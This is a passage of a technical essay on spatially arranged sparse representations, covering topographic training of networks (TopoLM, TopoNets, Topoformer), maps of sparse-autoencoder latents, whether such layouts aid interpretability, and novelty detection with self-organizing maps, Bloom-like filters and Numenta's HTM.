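The SOM itself doesn't cause this problem, since Rasa's method uses one too. In Rasa's method, the SOM arranges snippets, and a word can be active wherever it is frequent, so "jaguar" can have one cluster among the cats and another among the cars. In Pedersen's, each item is a single point and activates only the cells nearest to it. Someone who wants both parts and a layout for CLIP embeddings could train an SAE, then arrange its latents on a grid, much as Spillner and colleagues arranged the dimensions of GloVe.

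### Learning the parts and the layout together

Some methods learn the dimensions and their positions on the map together. The earliest one discussed here extends independent component analysis (ICA), whose components are still partly dependent in practice. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, use this remaining dependence to decide which components should be neighbours. According to Aalto University's *Independent Component Analysis and its Extensions as Models of Natural Image Statistics*, the aim is that components near each other on the grid tend to be non-zero at the same time. For example, several edge detectors are strongly active together along the edge of an object in a photograph, although nobody can predict which will be positive and which negative.

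Sparse coding achieves a similar layout with a change to its penalty. Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity*, place the dictionary entries on a grid and replace the sum of absolute coordinates with

λ Σ_g √(Σ_{j in g} aⱼ²)

where g runs over all the overlapping 3 × 3 neighbourhoods. On a grid whose opposite edges join, every cell belongs to nine neighbourhoods, so one active coordinate of size 1 costs 9λ. The cost of two depends on where they are.

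| Two active coordinates of size 1 | Neighbourhoods that contain both | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 6 | 14.5λ |
| Diagonal neighbours | 4 | 15.7λ |
| Far apart | 0 | 18λ |

For the side-by-side pair, six neighbourhoods contain both coordinates and add √2 each to the penalty, while six contain only one and add 1 each, for a total of 6 × 1.41 + 6 = 14.5. The ordinary penalty would be 2λ in every row. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving dictionary entries that are often active together into adjacent cells.

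*Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) describes arranging 400 dictionary entries on a grid whose edges are joined, so that border cells have as many neighbours as the rest. The entries, learned from patches of photographs 12 pixels square, are small striped patterns that change gradually from cell to cell. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), a review, notes that this ordering emerges automatically. The penalty encourages whole neighbourhoods to be zero together but does little to reduce the number of active dimensions within an active neighbourhood, so a vector may have more active dimensions than under the ordinary penalty. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Sparseness-Enforcing Projections* (Thom, Rapp and Palm, 2016) offers an alternative that fixes Hoyer's sparseness measure at a chosen value and can also arrange the dictionary on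 a grid.

The topographic variational autoencoder of Keller and Welling (2021), in *Topographic VAEs learn Equivariant Capsules*, brings the idea to deep networks. A variational autoencoder learns to generate data from random latent variables. In this version, each latent is

Tⱼ = (Zⱼ − μ) / √(Σ_{i in N(j)} Uᵢ²)

where Z and U are random numbers, μ is a learned offset, and N(j) is the neighbourhood of latent j. Neighbours share some of their U values. If all the U values in one area fall from 1 to 0.1, every latent there becomes ten times as large, but its sign still depends on its own Z. Trained on handwritten digits, the latents arranged themselves by digit, width and style.

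Keller and Welling also arranged latents in separate rings and trained on sequences in which an image gradually rotates or changes colour. The pattern of activity then moved around the ring step by step. A ring would suit hue better than a flat grid.

In these methods, "similar" means active together, whereas on a SOM it means having similar reference vectors. These criteria can lead to different layouts. "Dog" and "leash" are often active together, so a neighbourhood penalty would tend to put them side by side, even though a leash does not resemble a dog. Conversely, if an SAE has split the colour wheel into latents that are never active together, putting "orange" next to "yellow" does not reduce the penalty. The penalty could recover the order of the wheel only if neighbouring latents responded to overlapping ranges of colour.

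Other work, such as *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), trains whole networks so that nearby units respond alike. Whether people find such models easier to understand is a separate question.

### What shuffling changes

Shuffling any map's cells in the same way for every item leaves the overlaps and the number of active bits unchanged, because an overlap is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. Most of the results described above would therefore be the same after a shuffle. Rasa's scores for word pairs, the steps that separate the senses of "apple", and both of Pedersen's proposed similarity measures are all overlaps. Even when one map does better than another on such measures, the advantage must come from which bits are active, not from where they are.

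Rasa's tests on chatbot data also tested only the sparse code. The company fed its embeddings to a classifier that identifies entities, such as names and dates, and the user's intent. On entities, the Wikipedia map scored about halfway between simple word counts and the language model BERT. On intents, it did worse than word counts on three of the four datasets. Rasa points out that the classifier did not use information about which cells were neighbours, and suggests that using it might be the key to making the embedding useful. That may be right, but the experiment did not test it.

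A shuffle does change Rasa's merge rule, because the extra weight depends on active neighbours. Merging texts on the original map and on a shuffled one, then comparing how well each result matches related texts, would be a cheap test of whether the layout adds anything. It also changes measures that give credit for near misses. De Sousa Webber's software offers some of these alongside plain overlap. A simple one is

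s(x, y) = Σ Kᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ

with K equal to 1 for the same cell, 0.5 for adjacent cells and 0 otherwise. If the eight hues from the colour wheel have one cell each in a ring, "orange" and "yellow" have an overlap of 0 but a score of 0.5, while "orange" and "turquoise" get 0 on both. After a shuffle, "orange" may sit next to "turquoise" and the wrong pair gets the credit.

Still, a program can get the same scores from a table of neighbours, which has about 131,000 entries for 16,384 cells with eight neighbours each. On a SOM, it can also compare the reference vectors directly, which measures similarity more finely than the grid does. The grid is therefore useful to software mainly as a compact way to store which dimensions are related, and only people need the positions.

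### Tears and folds

Laying the colour wheel out in a straight line shows what can go wrong. One option is to cut the circle:

red, orange, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, purple, pink

Every pair of neighbours is similar, but red and pink, which are just as similar, are now at opposite ends. The other option is to flatten the circle so that its two halves interleave:

red, orange, pink, yellow, purple, green, blue, turquoise

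Folding the colour wheel keeps adjacent hues within two places of each other, but it puts yellow next to purple, its opposite. A tear separates some similar things but keeps neighbours similar, so the map still meets the definition of spatial order. A reader of a torn map can trust that adjacent cells are related but can't conclude that distant ones are unrelated.

The problem grows quickly with the number of ways things can vary. A cell on a square grid has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A cell on a ten-dimensional grid has 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048. Real embeddings don't fill all their dimensions evenly, but a flat map of them will nearly always have to separate many things that belong together.

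Topographic error, the share of inputs whose best-matching and second-best-matching cells are not adjacent, measures part of the damage. Berthier and colleagues compared their library with the widely used MiniSom on 16,000 artificial points in clusters, using a grid of 25 × 15 cells.

| Dimensions of the data | MiniSom, square cells | torchsom, square cells | torchsom, hexagonal cells |
|---|---|---|---|
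| 4 | 32% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 | 57% | 13% | 13% |
| 300 | 75% | 18% | 11% |

With 300 dimensions, MiniSom's map fitted the data as closely as torchsom's did on square cells, but for three quarters of the points, MiniSom's two best-matching cells were not adjacent. More dimensions did not always increase this tearing, which decreased on the hexagonal maps. The choice of software and cell shape affected tearing at least as much as the number of dimensions did, even though both libraries had the same nominal settings.

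In Pedersen's recipe, if the two best cells are often apart, the best ten will be scattered too, even for a photograph of one cat. Anyone who treats scatter as a sign of several concepts should first report the map's topographic error.

Rasa joins opposite edges of the grid, which removes the borders and lets a circle close without a cut. But a map joined this way can be misleading when printed as a flat square. When De Sousa Webber's fingerprint for "apple" is read row by row, its densest patch covers all four corners, which suggests that this map also wraps around. A reader would count four clusters on the printed square where the map has one.

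### Coding "not cat"

It is also unclear how the map should represent what an item is not. *“Not not bad” is not “bad”* (2013) explains that in logic the negation of "red" picks out everything outside the set of red things, but that vector models of meaning have no such simple rule. The direct equivalent for the SDR of "cat" would be to switch off the cat cells and switch on all the others.

Flipping every bit to negate a word is incompatible with sparsity. With 2,048 cells and 40 active bits for "cat", "not cat" has 2,008 active bits, or 98%. It contains every bit of "invoice", "Tuesday" and anything else that shares no cell with "cat", so it matches almost everything perfectly. "Not cat" and "not car" share at least 1,968 bits and have a cosine of 0.98 or more, which makes them nearly indistinguishable. A program could save space by storing only the zeros, but that is equivalent to storing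 "cat" marked as negated. Pedersen's recipe can't produce such a vector because it always activates K cells, and his post lists union and intersection as operations but not negation.

Subtraction works better because it starts from a sparse set of bits. De Sousa Webber gives the example of taking the bits of "Porsche" away from those of "jaguar", which leaves the big cat. The result can't have more active bits than "jaguar" had. But subtraction removes only the bits the two words share, so a cell for texts about Jaguar's racing history that never mention Porsche would stay on. A map could help, since a program could also remove active cells right next to the ones it has subtracted.

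Spatial order might allow a sparse form of negation. Someone who says that a car is not red usually means that it has some other colour. A program could express this with seven bits by activating only the seven other hues, rather than every dimension except red, if it can locate the boundary of the colour region.

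## Whether a spatial arrangement helps people understand a model

A program can work from a table of neighbouring dimensions, so the main reason to lay dimensions out on a map is to help people. Some researchers train a network so that neighbouring units on a grid respond alike, and others map the sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents of a network that has already been trained. The trained layouts come mostly from researchers who study the brain, where nearby neurons often respond to similar things. These researchers have measured how strongly the units cluster and how much accuracy the network loses, but they have seldom tested whether the layout helps anyone understand the network.

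### Training units to resemble their neighbours

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, arranged the 784 outputs of each attention and feed-forward layer of a small language model on a 28 × 28 grid. They then added a penalty to the usual training on next-word prediction:

spatial loss = ½ (1 − corr(r, d))

Here r lists the correlation between the activations of each pair of units, d lists the inverse of each pair's distance on the grid, and corr is the correlation between the two lists. For three units in a row, the two neighbouring pairs have an inverse distance of 1, and the pair at the ends has 0.5. If the neighbours correlate at 0.8 and the ends at 0.2, the lists correlate perfectly and the loss is 0. Swapping those two values raises the loss to 1. Rathi and colleagues gave every layer its own random arrangement of units, because otherwise the network could lower the loss by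 passing one spatial pattern from layer to layer.

Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, smooth the weights instead of the activations. The weights that connect one input to all the units on a grid form a picture. They blur this picture by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again. Their loss is lower when the cosine similarity between the blurred and original versions is higher. Suppose six units in a row have the weights (3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0), and blurring replaces each group of three with its average. The row stays the same, so the cosine is 1. The row (3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0) becomes (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1), and the cosine is 0.75. Units with similar incoming weights respond to similar inputs, so smooth weights also produce clusters of similar units.

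*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) restricts the network's connections instead of adding an extra loss. In a transformer, the dot product of one token's "query" vector and another token's "key" vector determines how much the first token draws on the second. Topoformer puts the entries of both vectors on grids and pairs each key entry with a patch of query entries around the same position. It also restricts each output unit of the attention layer to signals from nearby units.

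The layouts usually cost some accuracy. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Model | Test | Ordinary version | With layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | BLiMP (telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences) | 76 | 71 |
| TopoLM | GLUE (a mixed set of language tasks) | 65 | 68 |
| Topoformer, 1 layer | Whether a film review is positive | 83 | 75 |
| Topoformer, 16 layers | GLUE | 76.9 | 75.3 |

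Rathi and colleagues suspect that TopoLM gained on GLUE because the spatial loss reduced overfitting. The one-layer Topoformer lost only two points when it used just the patches of queries. For TopoNets, the drop in performance depends on the weight given to the spatial loss. In one comparison on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, accuracy fell by 3%, half as much as with an earlier topographic method, but at the heaviest weighting it fell by 25%.

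All three methods produced clusters. Rathi and colleagues measured clustering with Moran's I, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when neighbours have similar values. Units' preference for verbs over nouns scored 0.48 in TopoLM and 0.11 in the ordinary model. Averaging nearby units to imitate the coarse resolution of a brain scanner raised TopoLM's score to 0.81, close to the 0.96 in human brain scans. But it also raised the ordinary model's score to 0.60, so much of the resemblance to the brain comes from the averaging. The clusters were much clearer for concrete nouns and verbs than for abstract ones, as in an earlier study of people.

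In a ResNet-18 TopoNet, units selective for faces were in much the same places as units selective for bodies, and away from units selective for scenes. In their language models, Deb and colleagues found clusters of units that respond to short stretches of text, clusters that respond to long ones, and a third kind that fits neither description. Topoformer had clear patterns for animate against inanimate subjects and for concrete against abstract ones, but only weak patterns for points of grammar.

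Strong clustering doesn't guarantee that a map reflects the category being tested. When Rathi and colleagues ran the noun and verb test on Topoformer, its clustering score (Moran's I) was 0.66, higher than TopoLM's, but only 11% of its units had a statistically significant preference for nouns or verbs. In a network whose neighbouring units behave alike, even chance differences form smooth patches.

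In most of these tests, the researchers began with a category, such as verbs, and looked for the units that preferred it. A person trying to understand an unfamiliar network has to start with a patch of the grid and work out which category it represents. Binhuraib and colleagues admit that the dimensions that organise Topoformer's grid were "not easily interpreted". They also found that the average pattern of activity was almost the same for animate and inanimate sentences, and that the preferences were small deviations from this pattern. Someone viewing the grid for one sentence after another would therefore see nearly the same picture each time.

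Training for smoothness also changes what the units represent. Deb and colleagues found that activations effectively filled fewer dimensions as the layout became smoother. Neighbouring units then partly repeat one another, which might make a region easier to recognise but leaves less room for separate features.

### A test of interpretability

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, asked directly whether such training makes a network easier to analyse. They trained small vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of square patches, on ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 training pictures in 100 classes. Their penalty was

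α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of two adjacent units and the sum runs over all adjacent pairs. They call this TopoLoss, after the loss in *TopoNets*, though it has no blurring step and they credit it to the wrong researchers. They used three values of α and three random starting points for each, which gave nine networks.

The main test measured how much a group of units affects the output. For each of 20 classes, Ranka and colleagues found the 16 of the 384 units that were most active on pictures of that class. They copied these units' values from a picture of the class into the network while it processed a picture of something else, and recorded how far the output score moved. They did the same with 16 random units and divided the first result by the second.

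| | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the most active units, relative to random units | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Average distance between the 16 units on the grid | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |
| Selectivity of single units | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

Selectivity is 0 for a unit equally active for all 100 classes and 1 for a unit active for only one. A unit equally active for 34 classes and inactive for the rest would score 0.234. The penalty left selectivity almost unchanged, so single units became no easier to read, at least in terms of the 100 classes. Ranka and colleagues note that the classes may be too coarse to reveal units for textures or parts of objects. They conclude that the penalty concentrates influence in local groups of units without making individual units more selective.

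The evidence that these groups are local is weak. Ranka and colleagues chose the units by activity, not by position. With the strongest penalty, the chosen units were 9.95 apart on average, 6.1% closer together than without it. Random units are 10.62 apart, and 16 units in a solid 4 × 4 block would be about 2.1 apart, so the supposed clusters still spread over nearly the whole grid. At α = 0.1, the units were not significantly closer together than without the penalty, yet more than half of the effect's total gain had already occurred.

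The test never uses the units' positions, so shuffling the grid after training would leave every ratio in the first row unchanged. At most, the test shows that a smoothness penalty changes how much a network relies on different units. Even that result could simply reflect the size of the values being copied. The most active units have large values, so copying them makes a bigger change than copying random units, which may be why the ratio is 1.68 without any penalty. If the penalty makes activity more uneven, the ratio would rise for the same reason. A fairer test of the layout would compare a compact patch of the grid with scattered units whose values change by the same amount.

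The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. Ranka and colleagues report p < 0.0001 for the rise from 1.68 to 2.79, but that test treats 60 combinations of class and network as separate observations, when there were only three networks at each setting. Their test on the averages for the three starting points gave p = 0.082, above the usual threshold of 0.05. All three networks with the strongest penalty had average ratios above 2.5, so the effect may well be real, but confirming it would take more than three runs. In a smaller network with four layers, trained once at each setting, the ratio was 1.19 without the penalty, 1.42 at α = 0.1 and 1.12 at α = 1.

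Ranka and colleagues also trained SAEs on the networks and found that, with the strongest penalty, the average number of active latents fell by 11%, from 1,274 to 1,134. They warn that the drop in accuracy may explain much of this. A more basic problem is that these counts contradict their description of the SAE as a TopK model that keeps only 32 latents active at once. Either the description or the counts must be wrong, so the result is weak evidence about superposition.

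### Drawing a map of finished latents

Drawing a map after training doesn't change the network or its accuracy. The map can be informative only if the latents already have some large-scale order. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found such order in an SAE with about 16,000 latents for the language model Gemma-2-2B. The researchers counted how often each pair of latents was active within the same stretch of 256 tokens, grouped the latents by these counts alone, and then checked whether latents in the same group also had similar directions in the dictionary.

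When Li and colleagues sorted the latents into two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three groups, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The researchers call these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. A simple classifier predicted a latent's lobe from its direction with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

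With thousands of latents, even a weak link can be highly statistically significant, so this figure shows that the lobes are real but not that they are sharply separated. Each lobe also contains thousands of latents, and finer detail is less reliable. Li and colleagues looked for pairs of latents with parallel differences, such as Austria to Vienna and Switzerland to Bern, and at first found mostly noise. In the model's earliest layer, such differences varied mainly with word length. A map based on unadjusted distances could therefore put two words side by side because they are equally long. Similarly, Bhalla and colleagues found that similar directions did not reliably pick out the latents for a single concept such as temperature.

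Several groups have turned latents into maps that people can browse. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an interactive article from Google, plots 16,384 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. It uses UMAP, which places points on a flat surface, keeping close neighbours together where possible. Colours mark clusters, each named by a language model, and readers can search for a latent or point at one to see its label. The map makes it easy to see that many of the latents concern programming, though a table of cluster sizes would show this too. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* offered a similar map linked to a tool for using the latents, but the company had deprecated its demo by February 2026.

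### Distortion and clutter

A flat map of a large dictionary must misrepresent many of the distances between its directions. Most pairs of directions are close to perpendicular, so they are about equally far apart (√2 for directions of length 1), but no more than three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance from one another. A map of 16,384 latents therefore has to place some unrelated pairs close together and others far apart, even though the distances within these pairs are about the same in the dictionary.

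UMAP gives priority to close neighbours, but it can misplace even these. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, warn that similar latents may look separate and dissimilar ones may appear clustered. One of their examples has three latents about music albums. Two are each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP picture distorts how close they are.

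The tool SAE Semantic Explorer shows a graph next to the UMAP map. To build the graph, it covers the latents with overlapping balls in the original space, draws each ball as a node, and links two nodes if their balls share a latent. By default it shrinks the balls until none holds more than five latents. A reader can then follow links instead of judging distances, and a latent on the border between two subjects can belong to more than one ball. For example, one node held latents for "sugar", "honey" and "bee", which span food and animals.

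Yan and colleagues keep the picture small by showing only latents that match a list of concepts the user has chosen. This makes the tool better for examining known concepts than for finding unexpected ones. Neighbouring latents may also have unrelated meanings, even when the picture shows the original distances accurately. A search for "fox" led to latents about Fox News, and their nearest neighbour was "wolf".

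Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) argue in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* that a map with only one level is too crowded for discovery. Their Concept Explorer is meant to reduce this clutter without a list of concepts. It first shows a sample of representative latents, and selecting some of these opens a more detailed map of the latents around them. They tried it on 36,864 latents from the small language model SmolLM2. One representative opened into 20 latents for symbols and markers, which formed separate groups for programming symbols, placeholders and list separators.

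Concept Explorer puts latents close together if a language model has described them in similar terms. If a description is wrong, the latent ends up in the wrong place, and its neighbours will seem to confirm the mistake to anyone who checks. The map can't provide independent evidence about what a latent means, because its layout comes from the same descriptions it displays.

### Maps compared with ranked lists

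There appears to be no study in which people performed a task better with a map of latents than with a ranked list. Hussein and colleagues report no test with users, and the other two teams support their tools with examples they found themselves. Favourable ratings from people who had tried only a map would not be enough evidence, since the same people might have done as well with a list.

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) tested SAEfarer, a tool built around a ranked table. It helps people examine a model that sorts news articles into four subjects. A user can ask, for example, which of the SAE's 6,144 latents are most closely tied to science articles that the model mistakes for business news. The tool calculates the share of each latent's activating articles on which the model makes this error, then lists the latents with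 the highest shares first.

Five doctoral students who work on interpretability each explored the news model with SAEfarer for half an hour. They generally found the rankings helpful and clear. Most also wanted to see every latent active on a given text, and three were interested in groups of related latents, such as those often active together. A map could show such groups, but so could a second list next to each latent. The study did not compare the rankings with a map, and five specialists are too few to show how well other people would use the tool.

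A ranked list probably works better than a map when the user already has a question, because the question determines what to rank by. On a map, the latents tied to one kind of error may be scattered, and the user would have to colour the points by error rate to find them. A map helps more when the user doesn't yet know what to ask, or needs to find several latents that do nearly the same thing. In Marcílio-Jr and Eler's data, at least six latents have descriptions about arrows, bullets and similar symbols that mark menus or lists. Using only one of them to count documents with bulleted lists could miss many. Seeing all six together would help prevent this, although a text search of the descriptions might find them just as quickly. A map may also help with concepts that vary continuously, such as hue, if it keeps their order.

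The word intrusion test could be a quick first check of any layout. People would see the labels of four latents from one small area of the map and one from far away, and try to pick out the distant one. A good score would mean that people can recognise the areas, but not that the map helps them with any task.

To test whether the arrangement helps, researchers could hide a few known patterns in a collection of documents, as Jiang and colleagues did with their Croatian texts full of emojis, and ask people to find them. One group would use a map, another a ranked list with the same labels and search box, and a third the same map with its positions shuffled. The researchers would record how many patterns each group found, how long it took and how many false patterns it reported. If people did as well with the shuffled map as with the ordered one, the layout would not be helping them, and they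 would be relying on the labels and search box.

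## Novelty detection

A program might also use a map's layout to detect inputs unlike the training data, because the active cells for such inputs may be scattered. Pedersen's only evidence of this scattering is the picture of the Pyramids. His method always activates the K best-matching cells, so only their arrangement can indicate novelty.

### Measuring scatter

A 10 × 10 grid with four active cells is enough to test the idea. The most obvious measure of scatter is the average distance between all six pairs of active cells. The table also shows the number of groups of touching active cells, counting corner contact as touching, and the average distance from each active cell to the nearest other active cell.

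| Active cells | Distance between pairs | Groups | Distance to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2 × 2 square | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2,2), (2,3), (8,8) and (8,9) | 6.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Four random cells | 5.2 on average | usually 3 or 4 | about 3 |

A picture with two familiar concepts should produce two distant pairs like these, but their average distance is higher than that of random cells. Any threshold low enough to catch typical random scatter would also flag the familiar picture. The average distance between pairs therefore can't distinguish a picture with several familiar concepts from a novel one.

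The other two measures do better, because four random cells form three or four groups more than nine times out of ten. They still fail on a picture with four familiar objects, since each object may activate one cell. If the map is torn, even a single concept can form two groups.

An unfamiliar input may also produce no scatter. Suppose the embedding has dimensions for "cat", "car" and "monument", and the training pictures contain no monuments, so every cell has a zero in the third dimension. A photograph of the Great Sphinx might have the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8). The 0.8 adds 0.64 to the squared distance from every cell, so the ranking of cells by distance doesn't change. The Sphinx therefore activates the same cells as (0.6, 0, 0), and on a well-ordered map these form a compact patch in the cat region.

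The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. If p is the part of an embedding x that lies in the space spanned by the reference vectors, and r is the perpendicular remainder, then for every cell c

‖x − w_c‖² = ‖p − w_c‖² + ‖r‖²

Choosing the K closest cells discards r, which may be the best evidence that the input is new.

### Distance to the closest cell

The distance to the winning cell, called the quantization error, includes r. The program has already calculated this distance to find the winner, so keeping it takes almost no extra computation. *A Rigorous Link Between Self-Organizing Maps and Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to use it. A self-organizing map (SOM) approximates a statistical model that treats the data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, and the quantization error corresponds to the log-probability of the input under that model. *Sparse,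 self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) uses quantization error as one of its baselines.

*Robust Semi-Supervised Classification using GANs with Self-Organizing Maps* (2021) converts each distance d into a membership value between 0 and 1:

f(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Training determines α and β for each cell. With α = 10 and β = 0.5, a distance of 0.2 gives a membership of 0.95 and a distance of 0.89 gives 0.02. An outlier should have a low membership in every cell.

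Quantization error can still make a new combination look like a new kind of thing. Reconstruction error, the part of an embedding that a weighted sum of dictionary directions can't rebuild, avoids this problem. The table compares the two errors for a map and a dictionary that contain only "cat" and "car".

| Photograph | Embedding | Distance to closest cell | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
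| Cat | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Cat in a car | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.63 | 0 |
| Sphinx | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.80 |

An additive code can therefore make the distinction that scatter cannot. But reconstruction error will miss an unfamiliar item made entirely of familiar parts. *Generalization is not a universal guarantee* (2025) treats reconstruction error, distance to the nearest training items and classifier confidence as separate signals, though its autoencoder has a small inner layer instead of a sparse one.

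Neither quantization error nor reconstruction error depends on the layout. Shuffling the cells of the map would leave both unchanged.

### Storing what has been seen

Another approach is to keep a record of past inputs. *Novelty or Surprise?* defines an observation as completely novel if memory contains no representation of it. With sparse distributed representations (SDRs), the record can be very compact because a single vector can store many SDRs.

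Ahmad and Hawkins store a set of SDRs by taking their union, a vector with a 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. A new SDR counts as familiar if the union has a 1 at every one of its active positions. Every stored SDR passes this test, but a new one can also pass by accident if other SDRs have already switched on all of its bits. For M random SDRs of length n with w active bits each, a given position is still 0 with probability (1 − w/n)^M, so the chance of a false match is about

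(1 − (1 − w/n)^M)^w

(The paper's printed formula leaves out the second "1 −", which would make a false match almost certain. Its worked examples use the correct version.)

If a union stores M = 20 random binary vectors, each with n = 1024 bits of which w = 20 are active, the chance that a new random vector falsely matches the union is about 1 in 5.5 billion. The chance rises quickly as more vectors are added.

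| SDRs stored | Share of bits on | False matches, n = 1024, w = 20 | False matches, n = 2048, w = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 40 | 55% | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 33 billion |
| 80 | 79% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 160 | 96% | 42% | 18% |

Doubling both n and w leaves the share of active bits unchanged but squares the chance of a false match. This only postpones the problem. Allowing for noise also makes false matches more likely. If 18 of the 20 bits are enough for a match, the chance of a false one with 20 stored SDRs rises to about 1 in 4 million.

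These figures apply to random SDRs, whereas real unfamiliar pictures share features with familiar ones. Training also spreads the cells of Pedersen's map over the training data, so nearly every cell is probably among the K best for some training picture. The union of all the training pictures' SDRs would then be almost full, and a picture of the Pyramids would pass as familiar. Separate unions for each class would fill more slowly, but a picture of a cat driving a car could still pass if the cat and car unions together covered its active cells.

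A map's cells can also record how familiar an input is. *Vision-Based Novelty Detection Using Deep Features and Evolved Novelty Filters* describes how Marsland and colleagues used a SOM whose cells habituate to repeated sonar readings. The level of habituation indicates how new a reading is. The SOM's fixed number of cells made it hard to adapt to changing inputs, so they later used a network that adds cells as needed.

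### The fruit fly's novelty filter

The union works much like a Bloom filter, a compact record that programs use to check whether they have seen an item before. A web crawler, for example, can use one to avoid indexing the same page twice. In *A neural data structure for novelty detection*, Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues (2018) argue that fruit flies use a graded version of this filter for smells.

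A smell first activates the fly's 50 types of odour receptor neuron. Their signals pass through a relay to about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, each of which adds up the signals from about six randomly chosen types. Inhibition silences all but the most active 5%, which leaves a sparse code of about 100 active cells. One output neuron receives signals from 350 of the Kenyon cells, and a typical smell activates about 20 of these.

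In the model, each of the 350 connections has a weight that starts at 1. After each smell, the weights change as follows:

w ← δw if the Kenyon cell was active
w ← w + ε if it was not

Here δ is at least 0 and less than 1, and ε is small. The novelty score is the average weight of the active connections. In the simplest version, both δ and ε are 0, so a smell sets its connections to 0 permanently. If a new smell then activates 20 cells and shares five of them with a familiar smell, its novelty score is 15/20, or 0.75. An ordinary Bloom filter would only classify the smell as new. A positive ε lets unused connections recover, so old smells gradually become novel again and the filter doesn't fill up.

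Dasgupta and colleagues compared the model with another group's recordings of the output neuron. The more Kenyon cells two smells shared in the model, the weaker the neuron's response was to the second smell after repeated exposure to the first (correlation −0.94). However, the distance between the two smells' receptor signals, which can be calculated without a sparse code, predicted the response almost as well (0.91). The comparison also included only a few pairs of smells.

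They also tested the filter as a computer program, defining an item's true novelty as its distance from the nearest stored item. The table shows how well each filter's scores correlated with this distance on three of the five datasets.

| Data | Fly filter | Earlier similarity-sensitive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Responses of fly neurons to odours | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Responses of monkey neurons to faces | 0.51 | 0.40 |
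| Image descriptors | 0.54 | 0.35 |

An ordinary Bloom filter scored close to zero on all of them because it gives similar items unrelated codes. The fly filter is clearly better, but it only approximates a distance that a program could calculate exactly from all the original vectors. Its advantage is that it needs just 30 one-bit weights per stored item. It also needs no map, since the wiring that produces the code is random.

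Dasgupta, Hattori and Navlakha (2022), in *A neural theory for counting memories*, extend the idea to four levels of familiarity, which they call "1-2-3-many". Each encounter multiplies the active weights by the same factor. If that factor is one half, the response is 1 at the first encounter, 0.5 at the second, 0.25 at the third and at most 0.125 after that. Their reanalysis of published recordings suggests that the output neuron's responses can distinguish these levels.

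### Numenta's anomaly scores

Numenta uses SDRs to detect surprise, which differs from novelty because a familiar input can be surprising at the wrong moment. Its software, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), learns sequences and predicts the next SDR. Ahmad and Purdy (2016), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, define the raw anomaly score as

s = 1 − (active bits that HTM predicted) / (all active bits)

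If HTM predicted 30 of the 40 active bits, the score is 0.25, the fraction it missed. When several inputs could come next, HTM predicts the union of their SDRs, so any of them scores 0. If HTM predicts too many possibilities at once, this union can saturate, and almost any input will get a low score.

Some data streams are so erratic that a single high score means little. Ahmad and Purdy therefore compare the average of the last ten scores with the distribution of the last 8,000. They raise an alert only if an average that high would have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 under a bell curve, which puts the threshold about 4.3 standard deviations above the usual level. If scores normally average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is about 0.63. One score of 1 among nine of 0.2 raises the average only to 0.28, but six scores of 1 and four of 0.2 raise it to 0.68 and trigger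 an alert.

HTM detected an unusual pattern that came before a catastrophic failure in temperature readings from a large industrial machine. Each reading was within the normal range, so checking the temperatures individually could not have revealed the pattern.

On the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, a collection of 58 data streams, HTM scored 65.3 out of 100. The best detectors from Twitter and Etsy scored 47.1 and 35.7, and random alerts scored 11.0. But Numenta developed both HTM and the benchmark, and *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2015) explains that a single detection threshold for all streams is tuned on the full dataset. The comparison also doesn't show how much SDRs contribute, because HTM also differs from its rivals in its sequence learning and its statistical step. Ahmad and Purdy point out that the statistical step would work with other algorithms. HTM remains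 in use, and *A Hybrid Framework for Real-Time Data Drift and Anomaly Identification* (2025) combines it with statistical tests for gradual changes in the data.

### Sparse autoencoders against dense baselines

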